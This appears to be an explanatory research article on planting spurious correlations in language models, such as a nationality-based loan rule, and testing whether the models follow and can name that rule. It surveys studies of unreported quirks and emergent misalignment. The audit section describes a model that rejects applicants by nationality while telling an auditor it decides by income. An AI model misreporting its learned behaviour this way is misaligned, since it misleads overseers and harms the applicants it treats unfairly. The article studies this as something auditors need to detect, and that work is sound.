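# Varying the strength of a planted spurious correlation to find when language models follow a rule and when they can name it

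## Following a planted rule and naming it

Language models pick up habits from training data without being told to follow them. If most of the approved applications in a file of loan decisions came from one country, a model trained on that file may start to decide by country, though the file states no such policy. Researchers study this by planting a rule. They choose an input feature, arrange the training labels so that the feature predicts them, and train the model. Then they check whether its decisions follow the rule and whether it can state the rule when asked. A model can do one without the other, and which it does may depend on how strong the planted pattern is, how much data carries it and how long training runs.

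In an invented example, a researcher has 10,000 loan applications, each a short paragraph giving the applicant's income, expenses, occupation and nationality. Half of the applicants are Canadian and half are American. The researcher marks every Canadian as approved and every American as rejected. This is the *planted rule*, and nationality is the *hidden attribute* it depends on. Every application states it, so it is hidden only in the sense that nothing singles it out. A real bank would want to use a different rule, the *intended rule*, such as approving applicants whose income covers their expenses with enough left for repayments.

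The researcher then reverses 1,000 of the decisions, so that 500 Canadians are rejected and 500 Americans are approved. These 1,000 cases are *counterexamples*. The other 9,000 labels still agree with the planted rule, so the *correlation strength*, p, is 9,000/10,000 = 0.9. Nationality predicts every decision in the file when p = 1 and, because there are equal numbers of Canadians and Americans, gives no information about the decisions when p = 0.5.

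### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, call a correlation *spurious* when it ties the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. A model takes a *shortcut* when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. A file of loan decisions can therefore contain a spurious correlation even if no model relies on it. Under this definition, a correlation's strength doesn't affect whether it is spurious. The link between nationality and approval is as spurious at p = 1 as at p = 0.6, because nationality is irrelevant to the task the bank intended.

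Models take shortcuts partly because ordinary training scores only the answer, not how the model reaches it. Steinmann and colleagues add that training tends to favor whichever feature is easier to learn or less noisy. In the loan file, a single word gives the nationality, while applying the intended rule takes some arithmetic.

Researchers studied shortcuts long before they studied whether models can name them. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand questions, was reading its questioners' faces. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) discusses similar cases in animals and machines. Rats that seemed to tell colors apart were smelling the paint, and a small network trained to separate stars from moons used their position in the image. Research on whether models can name the rules they follow took shape in 2024. *Can Language Models Explain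 Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) reported that a fine-tuned GPT-3 could sort text by simple rules it could not put into words. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) showed that models can state facts that no single training document contains, and *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea to a model's own learned behavior.

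### How the rule gets into the model

Fine-tuning trains a working model further on a narrower set of examples. In *fine-tuning by imitation*, also called supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with the desired output, and the optimizer (the procedure that updates the model's weights) makes that output more probable. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring function rates them, and the optimizer makes the higher-scoring ones more probable.

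Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, used both imitation and reinforcement learning to plant one rule, that recipes must not contain garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. For imitation, Agarwal had the model write recipes for 900 dishes, used find-and-replace to swap each banned ingredient for a fixed substitute, and trained the model on the edited recipes. The prompts asked for a recipe but didn't mention the ban. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight recipes per dish, and each recipe's score was the fraction of the five ingredients it left out. Applied to the loan file, imitation would show the model each application with its decision attached, while reinforcement learning would let the model decide and reward it for matching the label.

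Many of these experiments train a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of added weights, and keep the original model frozen. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter adds to it the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. Training an adapter takes fewer computing resources, and it also allows a clean comparison, because switching the adapter off restores the model as it was before training on any loan decisions.

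### What counts as following, and what counts as naming

*Adoption* means that the model's decisions depend on the hidden attribute as the planted rule specifies. High accuracy on fresh applications from the same file does not establish this. In the star and moon example, Geirhos and colleagues point out that shape, size and position all sorted the training images correctly, so test images made in the same way could not show which of them the network used. Only images that broke the old pattern could show this. The loan file could have the same ambiguity if its Canadians happened to have healthier finances. The researcher therefore needs *conflict items*, inputs for which the two rules give different decisions, such as a Canadian whose expenses exceed their income. Another check is to change "Canadian" to "American" in an application, and nothing else, and see whether the decision changes.

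*Report* means that the model correctly states the planted rule when asked, with no training examples in its context. The researcher opens a new conversation that contains no loan applications and asks the model what decides whether it approves a loan. The model cannot be quoting a training example, since none states the rule, and it has no cases in context from which to infer it. A correct answer must therefore come from whatever fine-tuning changed in the weights, or from a lucky guess.

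*Connecting the Dots* shows that weights can hold such an answer. Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and a place labeled only "City 50337", using about 5,000 examples for each unknown place. Afterwards, the model could say that the city was Paris and answer questions about its food. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples into the prompt without fine-tuning, the model essentially failed, so the inference had evidently happened during training.

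The model may also be guessing the rule, which is the more awkward possibility. A model that has read a lot about discrimination in lending might well answer "nationality" without having seen the file. The *guess rate* is how often a model that never saw the planted rule would state it anyway, and it can be high. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, the experimenters trained a model to look up two numbers in a table, add them, and use the sum to find a color. The trained model often described the addition correctly, but they later found that it had guessed that rule about as often before any training.

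### Three dials and two thresholds

The experimenter controls three quantities. Correlation strength is p, as above. *Data volume*, N, is the number of distinct training examples, 10,000 in the loan file. *Training length* is the number of optimizer steps, whether those steps use new examples or repeat old ones. Showing the model 1,000 applications ten times takes as many steps as showing it 10,000 once, but gives it very different evidence about nationality.

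*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) varies the strength of a spurious correlation. In one of its tasks, which sorts attorneys from paralegals, the strength setting ranges from 0.5 to 1. At 0.95, men make up 95% of the attorneys in the training data and 5% of the paralegals.

Turning a dial up should eventually lead the model to adopt the rule and to report it, perhaps at different settings. The *adoption threshold* is the setting at which adoption passes a criterion that the researcher fixed in advance, and the *report threshold* is the equivalent setting for report. The researcher has to choose the criterion before looking at the curve because either outcome may emerge gradually. For example, a model trained at p = 0.8 might flip its decision on a third of the nationality swaps, and the criterion determines whether that counts as following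 the rule.

### Four outcomes

At any one setting of the dials, the loan model ends up in one of four states.

| Outcome | Change "Canadian" to "American" | Ask what decides a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Neither follows nor names | Decision stays the same | "Income and expenses" |
| Follows without naming | Approval becomes rejection | "Income and expenses" |
| Follows and names | Approval becomes rejection | "I approve Canadians" |
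| Names without following | Decision stays the same | "I approve Canadians" |

A model that neither follows the planted rule nor names it may have learned the intended rule, or it may have learned nothing from the file. Telling these apart requires checking separately whether the model decides by income.

It is easy to find models that follow a planted rule without naming it. Agarwal tested the recipe models on 100 dishes they had not trained on. The models left out all five banned ingredients for about 90% of the dishes, up from 4% before training. When asked to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use but they would avoid, they named an average of 0.16 of the five after imitation and 0.07 after reinforcement learning. The untrained model, which had no ban, named 0.48. Training therefore taught the models to follow the rule, but they named the banned ingredients less often than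 a model that was only guessing.

Models can also both follow a rule and name it, and a single training run can move from following alone to doing both. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose products for 100 fictitious characters, each with randomly drawn preferences over features such as noise and price. No training text described the preferences. At checkpoint 1,000, the preferences implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the true ones, but its stated preferences correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. By checkpoint 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, respectively.

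Good examples of naming without following are scarcer. Agarwal tried a third version of the recipe training, which rewarded the model for avoiding the five ingredients when asked what it would use itself and for including them when asked what a chef would use. This model named more of the banned ingredients than any other, an average of 0.76 out of five, but left all of them out of only about 3% of dishes. It barely counts as an example, because by Agarwal's account the model had come to mention those ingredients almost everywhere, so some also appeared in its list of banned ingredients. A convincing case would be a loan model that states the nationality rule far more often than it would by guessing, while its decisions ignore nationality. This is conceivable, since a model could learn that approved applicants were mostly Canadian and still decide by income.

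### Why one setting is not enough

Several of these experiments, like the published loan-approval one in *Do models say what they learn?*, train only at p = 1, which is a sensible way to show that an effect exists but cannot show which threshold comes first.

Suppose the loan model, trained at p = 1, both follows and names the rule. This result shows only that both thresholds are at or below 1. It would be the same if the model started following the rule at p = 0.7 and naming it at p = 0.9, or the reverse.

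If the model instead follows the rule but cannot name it, the order is still not settled, even though p cannot rise further, because the model may learn to name the rule with more training. A single run of one length cannot show whether the model would name the rule later or never. Had Atkinson and colleagues stopped at checkpoint 1,000, they would have had a model that chose well but described itself badly, and they could not have known that it would do both well 2,000 checkpoint steps later.

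Perfect correlations are also unusual outside the laboratory, where accidental patterns tend to have exceptions. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces one such pattern, the open model Tülu 3's tendency to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers to two-part math problems, to a subset of its training data that contains the phrase. Retraining the model with different numbers of examples with and without the phrase changed how often it appeared, and the model never produced the phrase when the data didn't include it.

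### Why the order matters for audits

Auditors would like to ask a model what it has learned. Betley and colleagues suggest that a model's descriptions of itself could help catch unintended biases, or behavior that an attacker has planted by poisoning the training data. Asking would be useful when auditors don't have access to the training data, and it takes far less work than testing every attribute a decision might depend on.

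Asking a model which rule it follows gives a misleading answer when p lies between the adoption and report thresholds, and the harm is worse when the adoption threshold is the lower of the two. For example, a loan model trained at p = 0.8, with an adoption threshold of 0.7 and a report threshold of 0.9, would turn Americans down for being American but talk about income when asked, and the auditor would pass it. If the thresholds were reversed, the model would tell the auditor that it favors Canadians when its decisions showed no such preference, which would waste some of the auditor's time but harm no applicant.

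Existing models give some reason to worry about that case. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to have known quirks, then asked the models about them directly. Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters described the quirk less than 10% of the time, and the larger models did no better. Adding an adapter, trained on many other quirky models to make them report what they had learned, raised this to 77.3% for the largest model. The adapter also led models with no planted behavior to describe quirks they did not have.

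In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found a sharper mismatch between behavior and self-description in models fine-tuned on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice. These models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 97% of test questions when the researchers took the worst of ten attempts. Yet when shown descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system, they chose the aligned one as the better likeness every time. Choosing between two descriptions is a cruder task than naming a rule, and the same models did rate themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original model rated itself.

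Atkinson and colleagues distinguish *faithfulness*, where the self-description matches the behavior, from *grounding*, where the process that produces the behavior also produces the description. A loan model could be faithful without being grounded if it had learned to discriminate and, separately, to say so. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found something like this separation for risk-taking: largely different directions in the model's internal activity changed what it did and what it said about itself. If loan decisions work the same way, further training could change how the model treats Americans without changing its answer to the auditor.

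## Setting correlation strength, data volume and training length

Correlation strength, data volume and training length are hard to vary independently. Raising the correlation strength p removes counterexamples, adding data usually lengthens training, and longer training usually repeats examples. If two of these settings change together, the researcher cannot tell which one led the model to start following the nationality rule.

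### What a value of p means

The loan file has equal numbers of Canadians and Americans, and its counterexamples are split evenly between them. Approved Canadians and rejected Americans therefore each make up p/2 of the file, while rejected Canadians and approved Americans each make up (1 − p)/2. Someone who applied the planted rule using only nationality would get p/2 + p/2 = p of the decisions right.

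The *phi coefficient* is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. To compute it, multiply the two groups that obey the rule, subtract the product of the two groups that break it, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals (Canadians, Americans, approvals and rejections). Each total is 1/2, so the divisor is 1/4:

φ = [p²/4 − (1 − p)²/4] ÷ (1/4) = p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1

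*Mutual information* measures how much knowing the nationality reduces uncertainty about the decision. Before the nationality is known, the decision is as uncertain as a fair coin toss, which is 1 bit. Afterwards, the remaining uncertainty is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), so the mutual information is 1 − H(p) bits.

| p (accuracy of the planted rule alone) | Phi coefficient | Mutual information (bits) | Counterexamples in 10,000 |
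|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 4,000 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 2,500 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An accuracy of 0.75 is halfway between no correlation (0.5) and a perfect one (1), but it provides less than a fifth of a bit of information. Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about as much information as moving from 0.5 to 0.85, so it makes sense to place several settings between 0.9 and 1, where evenly spaced values of p would leave a gap.

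These formulas hold only for balanced data. If 80% of applicants were Canadian and 80% of applications succeeded, with no link between the two, the planted rule would still match 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the decisions. The direction of the counterexamples also matters. If all 1,000 were rejected Canadians, p would still be 0.9, but every approved applicant would be Canadian, and nationality would provide 0.61 bits of information about the decision instead of 0.53.

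### Random exceptions and exceptions with a reason

The researcher can randomly select which decisions to reverse. If the original decisions depended only on nationality, nothing else in an application helps to predict the outcome. Approval is the best guess for a Canadian at any p above 0.5, and no model can expect to score better than p on new applications. A model that follows the rule at p = 0.6 is therefore predicting as well as it can. Random exceptions test whether a model can learn a weak pattern from training.

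Such a model may learn the strength of the correlation as well as its direction. At p = 0.75, imitation training reaches its lowest loss on new data when the model assigns a 75% probability to approving a Canadian. *Chunky Post-Training* similarly describes its retrained models as having learned a probability of adding "I hope it is correct", a phrase that accompanied 93% of the matching problems in the original data. A loan model that had learned the 75% probability would approve three quarters of Canadians if the researcher sampled its answers, and all of them if the researcher always took its most probable answer.

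Alternatively, the researcher can construct the data so that the intended rule explains every exception to the planted one. The researcher writes the applicants' finances first, decides every case by whether income covers expenses and repayments, and then adds a nationality that matches the decision in a fraction p of cases. Because the intended rule predicts every label and the planted rule fails on the counterexamples, the best policy whenever p is below 1 is to ignore nationality. At p = 1 the two rules agree on every training example, and nothing in the training data favors either one.

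A model that decides by nationality at p = 0.9 in this second file is using a worse rule than the one available. This could reflect a preference for features that are easy to learn, or training that stopped too early. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows why stopping early matters even for a very simple classifier, which adds up two weighted inputs, one that always equals the label and one that agrees with it with probability p. The first training step changes the weight on the unreliable input in proportion to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is the phi coefficient again. Later steps correct this, but the corrections shrink as the classifier fits its examples, so the unreliable input's share of the output falls only as 1/ln t, where t is training time. At that rate, increasing t from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only halves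 the share.

Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, measured a similar delay in small linear networks. The simplest network needed an average of 306 steps to reach perfect accuracy when the unreliable feature was uninformative, 1,420 when that feature was right 75% of the time, 2,664 at 90% and 3,680 at 96%. Before reaching perfect accuracy, the networks tended to get stuck at the accuracy that the unreliable feature alone would give. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built a dataset of the same kind from strings of +1s and −1s, and their networks eventually fitted the intended rule perfectly even at p = 0.99. These are small models trained from scratch, so the step counts don't carry over to a language model, but training length still matters to the design. When the intended rule explains the exceptions, an adoption threshold applies to a particular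 training length, and more training may move it.

Real intended rules are rarely perfect, and there is a simple way to place the cases between these extremes. Let q be the accuracy of the intended rule, and suppose that the two rules make their mistakes independently once the decision is fixed. For a Canadian whose finances point to rejection, the odds of approval are

[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − q) / q]

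These odds favor approval exactly when p is greater than q, so an ideal learner would switch to the planted rule on conflict items at p = q. Random exceptions correspond to q = 0.5, where the finances don't help predict the decision and any p above 0.5 is enough to favor the planted rule. Exceptions with a reason correspond to q = 1, which p can never exceed. If a bank's income rule explained 85% of past decisions, following nationality on conflict items at p = 0.9 would be good prediction, even though lending on that basis would be objectionable. Nagarajan and colleagues avoided such tasks because they wanted cases in which relying on the spurious feature could not be justified as good prediction.

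Both designs work best when the researcher reuses the same applications at every setting, so that the files differ in p and little else. In the design with random exceptions, the researcher can include the 100 decisions reversed at p = 0.99 among the 1,000 reversed at p = 0.9. In the design with a perfect intended rule, the researcher can keep the finances and decisions fixed and swap only the nationalities.

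### When most examples lack the attribute

Some published sweeps vary the share of training examples that contain the spurious pattern, which looks like p but is a different quantity. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared "10%" and "90%" spuriousness. In one of its tasks, these were the percentages of training pairs in which the correct answer to a question about a document contained an irrelevant date and the incorrect answer did not. At 10%, most of the other pairs lack this pattern, and they do not teach the model that answers with dates are wrong. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned models that read both images and text, and likewise varied the share of spurious examples across six levels from 0% to 100%, with random samples from ordinary benchmarks making up the rest.

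In loan terms, this is a file in which 1,000 applications mention a nationality and all of them fit the rule, while 9,000 mention none. The rule therefore applies to 10% of the file. By contrast, in a file with p = 0.1 in the sense used here, 90% of Canadians would be rejected and 90% of Americans approved, which is a strong rule in the opposite direction.

A rule that applies to very little of the data can still affect the model. Of the about 940,000 prompts in Tülu 3's post-training data, *Chunky Post-Training* counted 220, roughly one in 4,300, that teach the model that the institute Ai2 made it. Yet Tülu 3 sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models. A researcher should therefore report, for any training file with a planted correlation, both the share of examples that carry the attribute and the value of p among those examples.

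The same distinction applies when a researcher mixes in unrelated data, such as general conversation, to keep the model from losing its other skills. Adding 10,000 chat examples to the loan file leaves p among the loans at 0.9. But if the number of training steps stays fixed, the model trains on each loan half as often, which could be mistaken for an effect of the mixture on the rule. The researcher can avoid this by adding training steps so that the number of loan examples shown stays the same.

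Unrelated data can also affect the result. Tülu 3 learned to reject true statements about inventions from about 250 examples of correcting false statements about them, which were part of a set of about 11,000 prompts that taught it to push back against users. When the experimenters removed the rest of that set and varied only the invention examples, the model rejected true statements less often. In a loan experiment, the filler should be identical at every setting and should not include immigration advice or news stories about lending discrimination.

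### The share of counterexamples and their number

Raising p lowers two things at once, the share of counterexamples and their number. These could matter for different reasons. The share determines how far the average training step pushes toward nationality, while the number determines how many separate cases show the model that nationality can fail. Four files pull them apart:

| p | N | Examples that obey the rule | Counterexamples |
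|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 2,000 | 1,980 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.99 | 20,000 | 19,800 | 200 |

The first and last files both contain 200 counterexamples. If models trained on them behave alike, while the file with p = 0.99 and only 20 counterexamples produces much stronger adoption, the number of counterexamples is probably what matters. If adoption instead tracks p regardless of file size, their share matters more. The comparison is imperfect because the last file also has eleven times as many examples that obey the rule. Any two of p, N and the number of counterexamples determine the third, so no experiment can change one without changing at least one of the others. An experiment can instead use a grid that varies the numbers of conforming examples and counterexamples separately, as *Chunky Post-Training* did with its "I hope it is correct"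 data.

Removing counterexamples from a dataset raises p but also shrinks N. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used this kind of filtering in one experiment to create a perfect correlation in a set of restaurant reviews. It kept only positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative reviews that did not, which left 4,038 training examples. Filtering is a sensible way to build a single dataset with p = 1, but using it in a sweep would require adding new conforming examples to keep N constant.

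Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, varied how common one physical rule was relative to another while holding the expected number of counterexamples and the length of training fixed. They trained models to predict how objects move after a collision. The rare rule, which supplied the counterexamples, always had a 5% chance of being sampled, so its expected number of examples stayed the same over a fixed training budget. The common rule was 1, 4 or 16 times as likely, and other cases filled the remainder.

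A loan file of 10,000 applications could copy this by keeping 500 counterexamples in every version and including 500, 2,000 or 8,000 applications that obey the rule. Among applications that mention nationality, p would be 0.5, 0.8 and 0.94. The remaining applications, which don't mention nationality, would fall from 9,000 to 1,500. Some other count has to change when the file size is fixed, and changing this one should do the least harm, but the researcher ought to test that assumption.

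Researchers can also strengthen a correlation by duplicating examples. Nagarajan and colleagues started with equal numbers of images that obeyed and broke a planted correlation, then copied the obeying ones until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying added no new images, so any change in the network's behavior had to come from how often it saw each one. After such copying, p is 0.91 counting every copy but still 0.5 counting only distinct images, and a write-up should give both.

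### Data volume and training length

The number of training steps equals the number of distinct examples, times the number of passes through them (*epochs*), divided by the number of examples per step. Here too, if the number of examples per step is held constant, any two of the other quantities determine the third. The table shows the effect of increasing the loan file from 2,000 to 20,000 applications, with 20 applications per step.

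| Design | N = 2,000 | N = 20,000 | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three epochs | 300 steps | 3,000 steps | Training is ten times longer |
| 3,000 steps | 30 epochs | 3 epochs | The model sees each application a tenth as often |
| Single pass | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Training is ten times longer, with no repeats |

Fixing the number of epochs is common in fine-tuning, but a model trained on the larger file might then follow the nationality rule only because it trained for longer. If the number of steps is fixed instead, a larger file gets fewer passes. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot arms learning from examples, reports this problem in its results. Every doubling of the data halved the number of passes, so its curves could not separate the effect of more demonstrations from the effect of less practice on each. In single-pass training, data volume and training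 length are the same quantity. Qiu and colleagues ran their main experiments this way. It suits questions about learning from an endless supply of data, but it cannot show what repetition does.

Two training runs with the same number of updates can give very different results, depending on how often the examples are repeated. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on worked solutions to problems, using 200 to 51,200 examples and 1 to 256 epochs. After 51,200 updates, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39% on difficult math and science questions when trained on 32 passes through 1,600 examples, but only 17% when trained on one pass through 51,200. Part of the gain came from models learning to finish their answers, which a one-word loan decision hardly requires.

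The balance is different in pretraining, where a model first learns from large amounts of text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found that light repetition did no measurable harm compared with fresh text at the same training length. Small models trained repeatedly on a limited collection had their lowest loss on new text at around four passes. Neither result necessarily gives the right number of epochs for planting a rule.

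The kind of exception also affects how much repetition matters. Kopiczko and colleagues found that their models had almost memorized the training answers by 16 epochs, whether the file held 200 examples or 3,200. If the loan exceptions are random, a model can get them right only by memorizing them. Memorization can raise accuracy above p on the training file but not on new applications, so a gap between the two is a sign that memorization has begun. Such a model might still approve nearly every new Canadian, because it has learned both the general rule and a list of individual exceptions.

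The best protection is a grid of N against epochs in which several combinations share a step count. Kopiczko and colleagues made each smaller file a subset of the next larger one, which keeps chance differences between samples from being mistaken for effects of size. In a loan experiment, each subset should also have the same p and the same balance of nationalities. The write-up should state steps and passes separately, because an "epoch" is not always a full pass through the data. One test in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) varied the number of distinct sentences but kept every "epoch" at 1,200 sentences.

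### Checkpoints and the learning rate

It is tempting to vary training length by saving one long run at several points. Whether this works depends on the *learning rate*, which sets how large each update is. Most runs raise it briefly at the start (the *warmup*) and lower it later. Under the popular *cosine schedule*, it falls along half a cosine wave that reaches its lowest point on the last step:

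learning rate at step t = peak × ½ [1 + cos(πt/T)]

T is the planned length of the run, and this version ignores the warmup and falls to zero. At step 1,000 of a 10,000-step run, the rate is still 98% of its peak. At step 1,000 of a 1,000-step run, it is zero. Both models have taken 1,000 steps, but only the second has gone through the small updates at the end of the schedule. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) therefore warns against treating a checkpoint from halfway through a cosine run as though it came from a run of another length. Extending a finished run doesn't solve the problem either, because models that resume training after the cosine has ended do worse than models whose schedule had the right length from the start, according to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025).

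Checkpoints can still show the order in which abilities appear within one run, as in the fictitious-character experiment by Atkinson and colleagues. But a run planned to end at that experiment's first checkpoint might have produced a different model from the one saved there.

The safest way to compare training lengths is to train a separate model for each, with its own warmup and decay, as Kopiczko and colleagues did. It takes less compute to keep the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only in a short final *cooldown*, which *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) proposes as an alternative to the cosine schedule. Until the cooldown starts, the schedule doesn't depend on when the run will end. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for using the approach to train a family of Japanese language models,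 and describes a trial in which a 100,000-step run with a 20,000-step decay ended with a lower loss than a cosine run.

*Joint Flow-Matching Posteriors for Overlapping LISA Galactic Binaries* (2026), an astrophysics paper, describes a method that a loan experiment could use to get finished runs of several lengths from one main run. The main run saves its complete state at regular intervals. Restarting from the snapshot at epoch k and beginning the cooldown immediately gives a finished run of k/(1 − c) epochs, where c is the fraction of the run spent cooling down. With c = 0.2, snapshots at epochs 4, 8, 16 and 32 produce finished runs of 5, 10, 20 and 40 epochs. Together they take 47 epochs of training (32 for the shared part and 15 for the cooldowns), compared with 75 for four separate runs. However, *Survey of Optimizers* points out that the best peak learning rate may depend on the length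 of the run, in which case a single shared run cannot suit every length equally well.

### Accidental correlations

A file can have exactly the intended p and still contain other patterns that predict the decision. Canadian applications might mention Toronto, give incomes in Canadian dollars or be a sentence longer. A model that learned "longer applications succeed" would appear to follow the nationality rule on new applications from the same source.

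The choice of counterexamples can accidentally change more than the strength of the correlation. In *Beyond Surface Structure*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to label online comments as toxic or not, in files where mentions of identity groups tended to accompany toxicity. They held N at 4,526 and set p, the share of comments that obeyed this pattern, at 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%. Comments that obeyed the pattern had toxicity scores above 0.8 or below 0.2, but counterexamples only had to fall on the correct side of 0.5, so the comments became easier to judge by their content as p rose. The same would happen in the loan file if its counterexamples were mostly borderline applicants. A change in adoption could then come from clearer finances instead of a stronger rule.

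To look for such patterns before training, the researcher can list features that might matter (length, currency, occupation, spelling), code each as present or absent, and cross-tabulate it with the decision and with nationality. If the exceptions are random, features other than nationality should be unrelated to either. If the exceptions have a reason, finances will predict nationality to some extent, because both are correlated with the decision. In that case, the researcher should run the check separately among approved and rejected applicants, where nationality should be unrelated to every other feature.

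Some chance correlations will remain, and they tend to be larger in smaller files. The phi coefficient between two unrelated, balanced features typically differs from zero by about 1/√N, which is 0.01 in a file of 10,000 and 0.07 in a file of 200. Chance correlations are especially likely in small sets of counterexamples. With p = 0.99 and N = 2,000, there are only 20 counterexamples, and a feature present in half of all applications has about a 2% chance of appearing in 15 or more of them. Among 100 such features, about two would do so by chance, and the model could use them to recognize the counterexamples. Building several files with different random seeds at each setting shows whether a result depends on one of these chance correlations.

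Researchers can also check whether a model relies on a cue after training. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers using examples that contain a suspected cue but have the opposite label from the one it usually accompanies. If the classifier predicts the usual label more often on these than on examples without the cue, the cue goes on to more demanding tests. For the loan model, the researcher could take long applications that ended in rejection and see whether the model approves them more often than short ones, keeping nationality the same in both groups.

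## Choosing the attribute to plant

The choice of attribute can change the threshold even when two loan files have the same p, size and training length. The word "Canadian" appears in the application, but a rule to approve applications with an even number of spaces requires counting. The attribute affects whether the model reports the rule as well as whether it adopts it. "I approve Canadians" is short, easy to guess and embarrassing to admit, and any of these properties could change how often the model reports it.

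### How easily a model picks up a feature

In a 2026 study of what they called *feature strength*, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on texts in which two features always indicated the same category. In one case, every text in category X was Spanish code and every text in category Y was English prose. They then gave the model Spanish prose and English code. It put the Spanish prose in X and the English code in Y, which showed that it had learned to sort by language rather than by whether the text was code.

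The researchers ran such contests among 37 features, each with two values. Some features concerned style (formal or casual), some content (accurate or false), and others were marks that a program added, such as the word "walnut" inserted once. One language model wrote most of the passages, and another checked that each had the intended features. The researchers could build 663 of the 666 possible pairs. They ran each pair both ways (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests.

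Each contest produced a margin, which is the log-odds that the model gave to feature A's answer over feature B's, averaged over the two kinds of test text. The unit is the nat, and each extra nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The researchers then fitted one strength score, s, to each feature so that

margin of A over B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

The gap between two attributes' strengths predicts which answer the model will favor, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts the result of a game. If nationality had a strength of 9 and formal tone a strength of 4 (invented numbers), the expected margin would be 5 nats, or odds of about 150 to 1 in favor of the answer that nationality points to.

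To test the scores, the researchers refitted them with one pair left out at a time and used them to predict that pair's winner. The predictions were right for 92.4% of pairs. The results were also consistent, with A beating C in 98.4% of cases where A beat B and B beat C. Passage length predicted the winner only 53% of the time, so the scores were not simply measuring length.

The language of the passage and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (here, going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. Every sentence in one test passage was false, including a claim that an Emperor Neptune VII had installed engines under the Atlantic, but the trained classifier still sorted the passage by its flat tone, at odds of about 270 to 1. Exaggerating the losing feature like this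 moved fine-tuned models toward it by about 3.7 nats on average, which could change the result only when the two features were close in strength.

If the rule planted in the loan file were about whether applicants lie about their spending, the adoption threshold would therefore probably be higher than for nationality, at least where an easier rule competes with it. But the scores describe contests at p = 1. When the researchers added counterexamples, the outcome also depended on the number of counterexamples, and the model often used neither feature when the two were closely matched.

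Naming a feature in the prompt also changed what models learned. In one version, the prompt asked the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they used. Fine-tuned models usually relied more on the named feature, including in most cases where they had favored a competing one. They relied less on some of the strongest features when the prompt named them, perhaps because those features had little room to gain. In a 27-billion-parameter model, naming the feature worked even when the feature was lying.

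A loan prompt that asks whether the applicant can afford the repayments would favor the intended rule and probably raise the adoption threshold for nationality. It is safer to ask only for a decision and to use the same wording at every setting.

A single score per feature doesn't capture how the features' values are paired, which can change what the model learns. The model learned mood when it trained on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones happy. A researcher planting a nationality rule should therefore try favoring Canadians in some files and Americans in others. The scores may also differ between models. The fine-tuning ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.92 with the rankings in four larger models, but harmful advice became more competitive in the 27-billion-parameter one.

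The researchers called their work slightly less rigorous than a midway update from a research training program. They gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct and thought at least one conclusion was more likely wrong than right. AI tools had written much of the code, and nobody had reviewed it in detail. Their biggest concern was the process that generated the passages, which they had only spot-checked. Agreement between models does not remove this concern, since models trained on the same flawed passages could agree because of those flaws. The ranking is a reasonable guide to which attributes to try, but it can't replace a test on the loan file.

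### The same preference under reinforcement learning

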